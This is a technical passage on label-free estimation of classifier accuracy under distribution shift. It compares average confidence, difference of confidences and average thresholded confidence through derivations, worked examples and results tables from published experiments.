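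The 2021 study also included two small versions of CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images paired with text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, so it needs no training on ImageNet labels. It was well calibrated on ImageNet for its level of accuracy, which is encouraging because ImageNet was already a new task for it. But two small models from 2021 are limited evidence about today's much larger ones.

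*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that ECE increased with the severity of the corruption in traditional networks but decreased in current-generation ones, even though their accuracy fell. ConvNeXt, a modernized convolutional network, did far better than ResNet and kept reliable confidence under shift, which counts against the 2021 study's suggestion that the improvement came from dropping convolutions. The 2025 study also found that recalibration after training had important limitations under severe shifts, and suggests that the choice of architecture may matter more.

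A falling ECE is not necessarily good news for AC. Imagine a classifier that is underconfident on the source:

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Error of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 85% | 75% | 10 points too low |
| Mild shift | 74% | 70% | 4 points too low |
| Strong shift | 60% | 62% | 2 points too high |
| Extreme shift | 40% | 50% | 10 points too high |

When a model is underconfident, a shift first narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence because accuracy falls toward confidence. If accuracy then falls below confidence, the model becomes overconfident and the gap widens again. Minderer and colleagues saw this kind of improvement in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study trained with label smoothing. (Label smoothing moves a little of each training label's probability to the other classes, which lowers confidence.) After they applied temperature scaling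 on ImageNet, this family's ECE rose with the shift, as it did for the other families. Underconfidence may also explain the pattern in the 2025 study. If so, the newer networks start out underconfident, and a strong enough shift will make them overconfident.

Large pretrained models can also lose calibration before any shift occurs. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked ECE on validation data while they trained a ResNet-50 and fine-tuned two larger models, a ViT on CIFAR-100 and the language model Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions. All three models reached their lowest ECE early in training, and then ECE rose while accuracy barely improved.

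Xie and colleagues also followed groups of CIFAR-10 images through training. By the end, the classifier was nearly as confident on images that had received low confidence early on as it was on the easy ones. They measured this without a shift, but if hard images get almost the same scores as easy images, AC hardly changes when a shift makes hard images more common.

### Why calibration does not carry over

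A temperature fitted on the validation set corrects only the overconfidence found there. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap $d$ between the two logits and on the temperature:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}.$$

Suppose source predictions with a gap of 3 are right 82% of the time. Their raw confidence is 95%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 82%. Then the camera lens gets dirty, and predictions with the same gap are right only 70% of the time. The scaled confidence is still 82%, because neither the gap nor the temperature has changed, so AC is 12 points too high on these inputs. Correcting it would take a temperature of about 3.5, which nobody can find without target labels.

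Minderer and colleagues calculated the temperature that best suited the shifted data at each severity of corruption. Most models were slightly overconfident on ImageNet itself, and the best temperature tended to rise as the corruption became more severe.

Language data give a more extreme example. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested small language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The test set, ChaosNLI, consists of ambiguous sentence pairs, each with 100 human judgments. For one model, DistilBERT, a temperature fitted on ordinary validation labels left an ECE of 24.1% on pairs from one of the test set's two sources. A temperature fitted on part of ChaosNLI was 3.5 times as high and reduced the ECE to 4.1%. This is not a clean case of input shift, because Dogah was studying disagreement between people and fitted the second temperature to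 the full spread of their answers. But it does show how badly a temperature can fit when the new examples are more ambiguous than the old.

A second cause is that networks can stay confident far from their training data. The softmax has to divide all the probability among the known classes, whatever the input is, and an input's unfamiliarity doesn't by itself make the logits smaller. In a linear classifier without constant terms, doubling every feature doubles every logit. The logits 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.84, while 8, 4 and 2 give 0.98, so an input twice as far out in the same direction gets a more confident prediction. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 slows this growth in confidence but doesn't stop it.

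Ovadia and colleagues saw the effect when they gave digit classifiers images from a dataset that contained no digits. Most methods still made high-confidence predictions. In another test, they trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria and then mixed in sequences from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with confidence of 0.9 or more were right. Some of these errors were unavoidable because none of the 10 labels was correct for the new bacteria, but an accurate confidence score for those sequences would have been low.

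### When the model has the wrong shape

A model can also fail under shift because it cannot represent the true relation between inputs and labels, as logistic regression did in the circle simulation of Kivimäki and colleagues. They also ran the experiment with a straight true boundary, which helps isolate this cause because the same seven classifiers faced the same rise in hard points, from 20% to 60%. The table compares the changes in calibration error and in the average error of AC after recalibration on the source.

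| Classifier | Straight: calibration error | Straight: AC error, points | Circle: calibration error | Circle: AC error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.4% → 0.6% | 1.0 → 1.1 | 0.1% → 27.2% | 1.4 → 26.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.4% → 0.5% | 1.0 → 1.1 | 0.4% → 16.2% | 1.2 → 15.4 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.6% → 2.8% | 1.0 → 2.6 | 1.1% → 3.4% | 0.9 → 1.4 |
| Random forest | 0.6% → 3.0% | 1.0 → 2.9 | 1.1% → 4.1% | 0.9 → 1.5 |
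| Support vector machine | 0.3% → 1.3% | 1.0 → 1.5 | 0.6% → 1.0% | 0.9 → 1.4 |
| XGBoost | 0.5% → 0.9% | 1.0 → 1.1 | 0.4% → 0.8% | 0.9 → 1.0 |
| LightGBM | 0.5% → 0.6% | 1.0 → 1.1 | 0.5% → 1.1% | 0.9 → 1.1 |

The two boosted-tree methods, XGBoost and LightGBM, had AC errors of about 1 point, roughly what chance alone produces in batches of 500. Logistic regression did equally well on the straight boundary but failed on the circle, with the same recalibration method and amount of source data.

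The class proportions explain how it failed. In the circle problem the share of positive points rises along with the share of hard ones, from 19.9% to 48.2%. At every stage the accuracy of logistic regression equaled the share of negative points, and naive Bayes had exactly the same accuracies. Both models must therefore have called practically every point negative. For logistic regression, recalibration turned this into a confidence of about 80% on the source, which was correct there. At the end of the shift AC still gave an estimate near 79%, with true accuracy barely above one half. (The predicted labels had also drifted far from the true class mix, a gap known as pseudo-label shift, which matters for estimators that match outputs to an expected mix of labels.)

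This failure was gradual. With 40% and 50% hard points, the calibration error of logistic regression was already 13.9% and 20.1%, and the error of AC was 13.6 and 19.8 points. The near-perfect figure on the source was not a sign of this problem, but an accuracy equal to the share of the larger class would have been.

The two errors correlate closely but need not be equal. On the circle, the random forest's calibration error grew by 3 percentage points, but its AC error grew by only 0.6 points because part of the miscalibration canceled out.

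Kivimäki and colleagues warn that the results for boosted trees may be good partly because the problem was simple, with two features. They also argue that the pessimistic conclusions of the 2019 benchmark come only from image classification with temperature scaling and may not extend to other data. The Criteo experiment weakens that objection, because it used tabular data with two classes, and a single network's calibration still deteriorated with or without temperature scaling.

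### Does calibrating on the source help AC?

A classifier calibrated on source data may not stay calibrated on shifted data. The two papers that tested AC most widely on images reached opposite conclusions about whether calibrating on the source is still worth doing.

Garg and colleagues computed the error of AC before and after temperature scaling on the source, for 20 combinations of dataset and type of shift. Scaling reduced the error in all 20, by between 27% and 70%. Some of their results, as MAE in points:

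| Source and shift | AC, raw scores | AC, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 33.5 | 12.8 |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| BREEDS animals (Living-17), unseen subclasses | 35.7 | 26.1 |

Guillory and colleagues tested ten approaches on natural shifts of ImageNet, including AC with temperature scaling. They state that only their three methods beat AC with raw scores, which implies that scaling did not help. Their table of errors has no row for the scaled version, so the size of the difference is unclear. This evidence is therefore much more limited.

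Kivimäki and colleagues point out that neither paper reported calibration errors before or after scaling, and suggest that this omission might explain the contradiction. Without those figures, a reader can't tell how miscalibrated the models were or how much of the miscalibration temperature scaling removed.

With raw scores, AC was off by 18 points on natural shifts in Garg and colleagues' experiments but by only about 9 in Guillory and colleagues', on similar though not identical target sets. Garg and colleagues' networks were probably much more overconfident from the start. For ImageNet, they took a network already trained on it, reset the last layer to random weights, and trained it on ImageNet for ten more epochs (passes through the data). Guillory and colleagues used a dozen pretrained models, some of them trained on deliberately altered images, which tends to improve calibration.

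The starting point matters because source calibration can push AC in either direction. These invented figures show two classifiers with the same accuracies, 80% on the source and 65% on the target:

| Classifier | Mean confidence, source → target | After scaling | Error of AC on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident on the source | 90% → 82% | 80% → 71% | falls from 17 to 6 points |
| Underconfident on the source | 76% → 68% | 80% → 73% | rises from 3 to 8 points |

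The underconfident classifier does better without scaling because its two faults offset each other on this target. On the source, or under a milder shift, its raw scores would underestimate its accuracy. Averaged over a dozen models with different initial calibration, scaling could therefore appear slightly harmful even if it helps every badly overconfident model.

The way Guillory and colleagues chose the temperature may also have played a part. They minimized the negative log-likelihood on the source. Setting its derivative with respect to $1/T$ to zero gives the condition

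$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\,z_{ik},$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ for input $i$, $y_i$ is the true class, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability after scaling. The condition matches average logits and does not require mean confidence to equal accuracy, so AC can still be biased on the source itself.

In the simulations of Kivimäki and colleagues, who do report calibration errors, calibration mostly helped. Isotonic regression on the source data lowered the average error of AC from 2.4 to 1.3 points with the straight boundary and from 6.1 to 4.2 with the circle. Nearly all of the gain came from classifiers with poor raw scores. Under the strongest shift with the straight boundary, the error for naive Bayes fell from 6.8 to 1.1 points, while XGBoost and LightGBM, already well calibrated, stayed at 1.1. In one case, nearest neighbors,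 recalibration made AC slightly worse. It reduced the calibration error from 8.3% to 2.8% but raised the error of AC from 2.2 to 2.6 points, because the larger errors in the raw scores had mostly canceled out.

On balance, the evidence supports calibrating on the source before using AC, especially when mean confidence on the validation set is well above accuracy. Users can check that gap without any target labels. Even when calibration reduces AC's error, the remaining error can be large. After temperature scaling, AC was off by 22 to 30 points on average on the four BREEDS datasets when the target contained unseen subclasses.

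## Difference of confidences

AC makes no use of the validation set, so it repeats any overconfidence that the labels there would reveal. Difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues introduced, corrects for it. The estimate is the source accuracy plus the change in mean confidence from source to target:

$$\mathrm{DoC}_T = \mathrm{Acc}_S + (\mathrm{AC}_T - \mathrm{AC}_S).$$

In the example for AC, mean confidence fell from 84.7% on the ten validation inputs to 72.4% on the ten target inputs. DoC subtracts this 12.3-point drop from the source accuracy of 80%, which gives an estimate of 67.7%. AC gave 72.4%.

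The estimator's name and sign vary in the literature. Guillory and colleagues call it DoC-Feat and use DoC for a version that adds a regression (fitted DoC, below). Garg and colleagues write DoC as an estimate of error, but they add the change in mean confidence to the source error, although a fall in confidence should raise the estimated error. In the example, the misprinted formula gives an error of 20 − 12.3 = 7.7%, which implies that accuracy rose to 92.3%. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) has the same sign error. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) has the correct sign.

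### A constant correction

Let $g_S = \mathrm{AC}_S - \mathrm{Acc}_S$ be the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the source, and $g_T$ the same gap on the target. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\mathrm{DoC}_T = \mathrm{AC}_T - g_S, \qquad \mathrm{DoC}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_T = g_T - g_S.$$

The error of AC is $g_T$, and DoC corrects for it by subtracting the gap on the source. DoC is therefore exact when the two gaps are equal, however large they are. If a classifier is 10 points overconfident on both the source and the target, AC overestimates its target accuracy by 10 points, but DoC has no error.

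DoC is closer to the truth than AC when $|g_T - g_S| < |g_T|$. Squaring both sides and simplifying gives $g_S^2 < 2\,g_S\,g_T$, which holds only if the target gap has the same sign as the source gap and is more than half as large. For a classifier that is 10 points overconfident on the source:

| Gap on the target | Error of AC | Error of DoC |
|---|---|---|
| 18 points overconfident | 18 too high | 8 too high |
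| 10 points overconfident | 10 too high | 0 |
| 8 points overconfident | 8 too high | 2 too low |
| 4 points overconfident | 4 too high | 6 too low |
| 3 points underconfident | 3 too low | 13 too low |

A shrinking gap makes DoC worse than AC only if it shrinks by more than half, as the third row shows. Kivimäki and colleagues therefore go too far in stating that DoC is necessarily worse whenever the gap shrinks. They are right that DoC is worse than AC when an overconfident model becomes underconfident, or the reverse.

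The reverse case is more worrying because it makes DoC too optimistic. Under the strong shift imagined earlier, an underconfident classifier's accuracy fell from 85% to 60% and its mean confidence from 75% to 62%, so AC was only 2 points too high. DoC gives 85 + 62 − 75 = 72%, which is 12 points too high. Users can check for this risk in advance by looking for underconfidence on the source validation set.

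Under covariate shift, the bias of AC is the source average of $w(X)(S - C)$, the density ratio times confidence minus correctness. Subtracting $g_S$, the plain source average of $S - C$, leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(w(X) - 1)(S - C)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_S\big(w(X),\, S - C\big),$$

because density ratios average to 1 on the source. DoC is therefore unbiased if the shift does not favor inputs on which the classifier is especially overconfident or underconfident. Real shifts often do favor such inputs. Blurred or unfamiliar images become more frequent, and networks tend to be more overconfident on those.

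The correction also adds noise, since it is estimated from a finite validation set. For a fully calibrated classifier with 80% accuracy and 1,000 validation examples, the measured source gap has a standard error of up to 1.3 points, so a correction of 1 point may be due to chance alone.

### DoC after calibration

If a classifier is calibrated in the large on the source, $g_S$ is zero and DoC equals AC. Kivimäki and colleagues therefore left DoC out of their simulation with calibrated scores. In their experiments with recalibrated classifiers, DoC's average error was only 0.3 points higher than AC's with the straight boundary and 0.1 points higher with the circle.

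Garg and colleagues compared the two estimators before and after temperature scaling on the source. Their errors for one network architecture, as MAE in points, include these:

| Source and shift | AC, raw | DoC, raw | AC, scaled | DoC, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 23.6 | 14.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 33.5 | 5.9 | 12.8 | 4.5 |
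| Cell microscopy, new batches | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Living-17, unseen subclasses | 35.7 | 31.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 |

The satellite images are close to the ideal case for DoC. The raw scores were far too high, but by a similar amount on source and target, so subtracting the source gap removed most of the error. On Living-17, a BREEDS dataset of animals, the network was only slightly overconfident on the source but badly overconfident on new subclasses, so a constant correction could remove little of the error.

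After scaling, AC and DoC usually give similar results, as expected. The satellite images are an exception, but AC's error on them varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 12 points), so scaling probably left a large source gap in at least one run.

DoC also improves with temperature scaling, although it already removes the source gap. One reason is that raw scores near 1 change little under a shift. Suppose the gap between the two logits of a binary classifier shrinks from 4 to 2. The raw confidence falls from 98% to 88%, a drop of 10 points. With a temperature of 2, it falls from 88% to 73%, a drop of 15 points. The larger drop is closer to the truth if accuracy has fallen sharply.

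Li and colleagues, whose MOVAL tool estimates accuracy and other metrics from confidence, found a similar advantage for scaling. They describe DoC as subtracting $g_S$ from each confidence score and clipping the results to the range from 0 to 1. Over 197 shifts of photographs and skin-lesion images, DoC had an MAE of 10.4 points, compared with 7.3 for AC with the team's own form of temperature scaling. The training data were imbalanced, which tends to make networks overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones, and subtracting one constant cannot correct both errors. The team therefore computed a separate gap for each predicted class, but this lowered DoC's MAE only to 9.8 points.

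A broader comparison suggests that the plain correction now adds little. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both estimators on 18 groups of image shifts in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. The average MAE was 12.3 points for AC and 12.7 for DoC, and DoC was worse in 14 of the 18 groups, usually by less than a point. This pattern would arise if the classifiers were slightly underconfident on the source data and overconfident on the target data, because DoC would then raise AC's estimate, which is already too high.

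### Fitting the correction

Under shift, accuracy often falls faster than confidence. Fitted DoC tries to learn how much faster. Guillory and colleagues do this separately for each classifier:

1. Make shifted versions of the labeled source test images, for example by adding noise or fog at several intensities.
2. For each version, compute the fall in mean confidence, $\Delta_{\mathrm{conf}} = \mathrm{AC}_S - \mathrm{AC}_T$.
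3. Use the labels to compute the fall in accuracy, $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}} = \mathrm{Acc}_S - \mathrm{Acc}_T$.
4. Fit a line $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}} \approx a + b\,\Delta_{\mathrm{conf}}$ by least squares.
5. For a new, unlabeled target, measure $\Delta_{\mathrm{conf}}$, read the expected fall in accuracy off the line, and subtract it from the source accuracy.

Plain DoC is the special case $a = 0$, $b = 1$. Suppose corruptions lower mean confidence by 5, 10 and 20 points and accuracy by 8, 16 and 32 points, respectively. The line then has $a = 0$ and $b = 1.6$. In the ten-score example, the 12.3-point fall in confidence gives an estimated 19.7-point fall in accuracy, so the accuracy estimate is 60.3% instead of plain DoC's 67.7%.

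Rewriting the line in terms of the gaps shows what it assumes:

$$g_T = g_S + a + (b - 1)\,\Delta_{\mathrm{conf}}.$$

Fitted DoC lets overconfidence grow with the shift, but only along the line found on the corrupted images.

When a target such as ImageNet-R contains only some of the source classes, Guillory and colleagues restrict the probabilities to the shared classes on both datasets, as they do on the target for AC. They also recompute the source accuracy and mean confidence using only the source images from these classes. Without this step, DoC would compare different sets of classes, some easier than others. The user has to know which classes can occur in the target.

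The same team also tried a version with entropy, difference of entropies (DoE). Entropy measures how spread out all the probabilities are:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k(x)\,\log p_k(x).$$

Two predictions can have the same confidence but different entropies. If a classifier gives 0.6 to its top class and 0.4 to one other, the entropy is 0.67 (with natural logarithms). If it spreads the 0.4 evenly over 999 others, the entropy is 3.4. DoE takes the difference in mean entropy between source and target. Since entropy is not on the same scale as accuracy, DoE needs the regression to turn that difference into an accuracy estimate.

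### The 2021 experiments

Guillory and colleagues tested these methods on a dozen ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to ResNets and related networks. They fitted the regressions on 11 types of noise, weather and digital corruption. The natural test sets were three versions of ImageNet-V2, a set of video frames, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. They also tested on eight held-out corruptions, mostly blurs, and on the adversarially chosen images of ImageNet-A. The table gives MAE in points.

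| Estimator | Natural shifts | Held-out corruptions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 23 | 33 | 87 |
| AC | 9.2 | 7.6 | 47.6 |
| DoC | 7.2 | 4.3 | 47.4 |
| DoE, fitted | 7.5 | 4.5 | 52.4 |
| Fitted DoC | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |
| Fréchet distance, fitted | 11.3 | 3.9 | 71.3 |

The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of the network's internal features on two datasets. On new corruptions, it worked as well as the fall in confidence as an input to the regression, but on natural shifts it did worse than AC, which needs no fitting. An evaluation on corruptions alone would not have revealed this weakness, which is a strong reason to distrust estimators tested only on synthetic data.

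Fitted DoC roughly halved the error of AC on each natural test set. The hardest sets were ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where its error still exceeded AC's error on the sets of ordinary photographs. Almost all its estimates on natural shifts were too high. With fitted DoC, a single ResNet-101 also predicted its own accuracy better than an ensemble of five ResNets did, even though ensembles had done so well in the 2019 calibration benchmark.

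On ImageNet-A, plain DoC barely improved on AC, because a correction based on the source gap is far too small when confidence exceeds accuracy by nearly 50 points. Fitting on natural shifts instead of corruptions lowered the error of fitted DoC from 38.9 to 29.3 points, which is still much too large for practical use.

One classifier, trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, did not benefit on natural shifts. Both methods alter the training images to make a network more robust. Guillory and colleagues suspect that a network trained on altered images reacts unusually to corruptions, which distorts the line. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that AugMix is known to improve calibration, which would make AC hard to beat. Both explanations may be true, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

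### Whether the regression transfers

Fitted DoC is useful only if the line holds for shifts that were not used to fit it. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on natural shifts and applied it to the mostly blurred images, the MAE was 9.6 points, compared with 4.3 for plain DoC and about 7.5 for AC. Even in the usual setup, with the line fitted on some corruptions and tested on others, fitted DoC was worse than AC on two of the eight held-out types, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. The choice of corruptions for fitting also affected the error on natural shifts, which rose from 5.0 to 6.6 points when the held-out group replaced the original one.

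Garg and colleagues tested transfer more directly with the four BREEDS datasets. They fitted the line on natural and synthetic shifts of subclasses that the classifier had seen in training, then applied it to shifted images of subclasses it had not seen. They used a robust form of regression that limits the influence of outliers. For comparison they ran average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts scores above a threshold, without any regression. The figures are again MAE in points:

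| Dataset | DoC | Fitted DoC | ATC, no regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 24.4 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Entity-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Entity-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

Fitting the regression helped a great deal on all four datasets, so part of what it learned carried over. But the remaining errors are large, and ATC did better on three of the four without using any labeled shifts. When Garg and colleagues plotted estimated against true accuracy for Living-17, the seen and unseen subclasses followed clearly different lines. A plausible reason is that noise makes a familiar dog hard to recognize, which lowers confidence, whereas a clear photograph of an unfamiliar breed can look convincingly like another animal. The same fall in mean confidence would then go with a larger fall in accuracy on the unseen subclasses.

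Garg and colleagues object that users must know roughly what kind of shift to expect in order to choose suitable training shifts, and this is often unknown before deployment. Kivimäki and colleagues add that producing several shifted datasets may not be feasible. Standard programs can add fog or noise to photographs, but a bank that scores loan applications has no ready-made set of realistic corruptions.

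## Average thresholded confidence

AC and DoC both average the confidence scores, so they depend on how high those scores are. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses only the side of a threshold on which each score falls. It treats predictions above the threshold as right and those below it as wrong:

1. Compute the classifier's error rate on the validation set.
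2. Choose a threshold $t$ so that the same fraction of validation scores falls below $t$.
3. Report the fraction of target scores at or above $t$ as the estimated accuracy.

With $S$ for the score of a random prediction,

$$P_S(S < t) = 1 - \mathrm{Acc}_S, \qquad \mathrm{ATC}_T = P_T(S \ge t).$$

In the ten-score example, the classifier got two of its ten validation predictions wrong, so two source scores must fall below $t$. With a threshold of .70, only .55 and .60 do. Five of the ten target scores are above .70, so the estimated target accuracy is 50%. AC gave 72.4% and DoC gave 67.7%.

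A threshold of .61 or .75 would also leave two source scores below it, but would give a target estimate of 70% or 40%, respectively. With thousands of validation examples, the gaps between neighboring scores are usually tiny, so this ambiguity disappears. ATC's estimate still depends heavily on how many target scores lie close to the threshold, whereas a small change in any one score hardly changes an average.

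For any target, some threshold gives the right accuracy estimate, but finding it directly requires target labels. Earlier work had not settled how to choose the threshold in practice. Garg and colleagues' main finding, based on experiments, is that the threshold from the source often works well on the target too.

### When the estimate is exact

ATC can go wrong on an individual prediction in two ways. A wrong prediction can score above $t$, and a right one can score below it. With $C$ again equal to 1 for right predictions and 0 for wrong ones, the estimate and the true accuracy both include the right predictions above $t$:

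$$\mathrm{ATC}_T = P_T(C=1,\, S \ge t) + P_T(C=0,\, S \ge t),$$

$$\mathrm{Acc}_T = P_T(C=1,\, S \ge t) + P_T(C=1,\, S < t).$$

Subtracting gives the error of ATC:

$$\mathrm{ATC}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_T = P_T(C=0,\, S \ge t) - P_T(C=1,\, S < t).$$

ATC is therefore exact when wrong predictions above $t$ are as common as right predictions below it. The choice of $t$ guarantees this balance on the source, but not on the target. Suppose that among 1,000 source predictions, 60 wrong ones score above $t$ and 60 right ones score below it. If these numbers rise to 150 and 90 among 1,000 target predictions, ATC's estimate is 6 percentage points too high. If both rise to 150, the estimate is still exact, even though the scores have become much worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

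Calibration is not part of the condition. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, explain that counting makes ATC less sensitive than AC to errors in the absolute scale of the scores. They add that the relationship between scores and errors must stay stable from validation to deployment. This stability helps, but the balance can hold without it, as in the second case above.

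Under covariate shift, the density ratio $w$ gives the error a form that resembles the one for DoC. Let $A$ be 1 if a score is at or above $t$ and 0 otherwise. Since $A - C$ averages to zero on the source,

$$\mathrm{ATC}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_T = \mathrm{Cov}_S\big(w(X),\, A - C\big).$$

The corresponding formula for DoC has $S - C$ in place of $A - C$. Neither quantity is always closer to zero than the other, so neither estimator is better under every covariate shift.

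### Only the order of the scores matters

Squaring all the scores in the example lowers the threshold from .70 to .49, but the same target scores remain above it. The same is true for any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. ATC depends only on how the target scores rank against the source scores, so even severe overconfidence doesn't harm the estimate as long as the ranking is right.

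Temperature scaling leaves ATC unchanged in a binary problem. A larger gap between the two logits gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so scaling keeps the examples in the same order of confidence. Using negative entropy instead of maximum confidence as the score also makes no difference, because with two classes each determines the other. Garg and colleagues therefore report a single ATC error of 7.1 points for the online comments in WILDS, a binary task.

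With three or more classes, the order can change:

| Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, −4 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Besides its top class, the second input has two classes with moderately high probabilities. A higher temperature raises both probabilities, so confidence falls further on this input than on the first, which has only one other class with a substantial probability.

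In practice, scaling often lowers the error of ATC. Garg and colleagues made 19 comparisons on multiclass tasks with their main networks, and scaling lowered the error in all 19 when the score was maximum confidence. When the score was negative entropy, scaling lowered the error in 13 and raised it in six. The largest increase was on ImageNet corruptions, from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

### A model in which the threshold carries over

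Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple binary problem with two features. The sign of the reliable feature always gives the true label, while the spurious feature usually agrees with the label, but only by association. In telling cows from camels, the animal's shape would be the reliable feature and a background of grass or sand the spurious one. A classifier trained on a finite sample typically gives some weight to the spurious feature. The shift changes how often that feature agrees with the label.

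Suppose the strength of the reliable feature is spread evenly between 0.5 and 4.5, and the classifier gives it a weight of 1. The spurious feature shifts the gap between the logits by 1.5 toward the class it indicates. If the features agree, the gap is at least 2 and the prediction is always right. If they conflict, the gap is the absolute difference between the strength and 1.5, and the prediction is wrong whenever the strength is below 1.5.

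Suppose the features conflict for 20% of source inputs. A quarter of these predictions are wrong, so the source accuracy is 95%, and the threshold must leave 5% of all scores below it. A gap of 0.5, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.62, does this. The conflicting inputs then divide as follows:

| Strength of reliable feature | Prediction | Score | Share of conflicting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
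| 0.5 to 1 | Wrong | Above $t$ | 12.5% |
| 1 to 1.5 | Wrong | Below $t$ | 12.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | Right | Below $t$ | 12.5% |
| 2 to 4.5 | Right | Above $t$ | 62.5% |

ATC's two kinds of mistake, shown in the first and third rows, are equally common. Both occur only among conflicting inputs, so they become more or less common together as the share of those inputs changes. When 80% of inputs are conflicting, the true accuracy and the ATC estimate are both 80%. The same threshold works for every other share.

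Unlike ATC, AC depends on the scale of the weights. In this example AC gives 79% on the target, which happens to be close. If both weights are four times as large, AC rises to 93% while ATC remains at 80%, even though every prediction and the order of all scores stay the same.

The theorem also limits the error that comes from a finite validation set. Let $n$ be its size and $p$ the share of source inputs on which the features agree. For a classifier that gives the spurious feature a positive weight, as this one does, and a large enough $n$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

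$$|\mathrm{ATC}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_T| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}{n\,(1-p)}}.$$

With 10,000 validation examples, $p = 0.8$ and 95% probability, the limit is about 5 points. The factor $1-p$ appears because only the conflicting inputs help locate the threshold. If these inputs are rare in the source data, even a large validation set contains few useful examples.

ATC becomes inaccurate in the same model if the reliable feature becomes weak enough. Suppose its strength on the target ranges only from 0.5 to 1.75. Among conflicting inputs, wrong predictions above the threshold then make up 40% and right ones below it only 20%, because the shorter range removes some of the right predictions that used to balance the wrong ones. If 80% of inputs conflict, the true accuracy is 36%, but ATC estimates 52%. Garg and colleagues also found that a shorter range leads to overestimates. In this example,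 ATC overestimates accuracy only when the top of the range falls below 2, since a smaller reduction keeps the two kinds of mistake equal.

The probability of each label given the input stays the same throughout, so ATC can fail badly even under pure covariate shift. Reliable features can also weaken in practice. Blur, for example, makes an animal's shape less distinct but leaves the background color intact.

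### Results on images and text

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with AC and DoC on 20 combinations of dataset and shift. The table gives MAE in points for 11 of these combinations after temperature scaling, averaged over four training runs. ATC uses negative entropy as its score here.

| Source and shift | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
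| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Cell microscopy, new batches | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, demographic groups | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Entity-13, unseen subclasses | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30, unseen subclasses | 26.3 | 25.4 | 10.6 |
| Living-17, unseen subclasses | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
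| Nonliving-26, unseen subclasses | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC had the lowest error of the three in all 20 combinations. It also beat a method that trains a second network and estimates the classifier's error as the rate at which the two networks disagree. That method's estimates were off by 6.2 points on the natural shifts of ImageNet and by 20.6 on the unseen subclasses of Entity-13.

The 0.8-point error for ImageNet is an average over only four target sets (three versions of ImageNet-V2 and the sketches), and the CIFAR-10 figure comes from just one. With a second architecture, ResNet-50, the error on ImageNet's natural shifts was similar, at 0.7 points. On unseen subclasses, it was 9.9 points for Entity-13 and 15.7 for Nonliving-26, so the choice of network can change the error by several points.

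In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) trained their own networks and mostly confirmed the ranking. On the unseen subclasses of Entity-30, AC was off by 27.6 points, DoC by 26.8 and ATC with entropy by 8.6. But ATC did worse than AC on two WILDS datasets, with an error of 6.9 points against 5.2 on cell microscopy and 2.3 against 1.5 on online comments.

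In their plots for Nonliving-26, ATC predicted an error rate of about 10% for some target sets where the true rate was close to 100%, a failure that an average hides. A user would have trusted a classifier that got almost everything wrong. The balance condition failed because nearly all the predictions were wrong and scored above the threshold, while almost no correct predictions scored below it.

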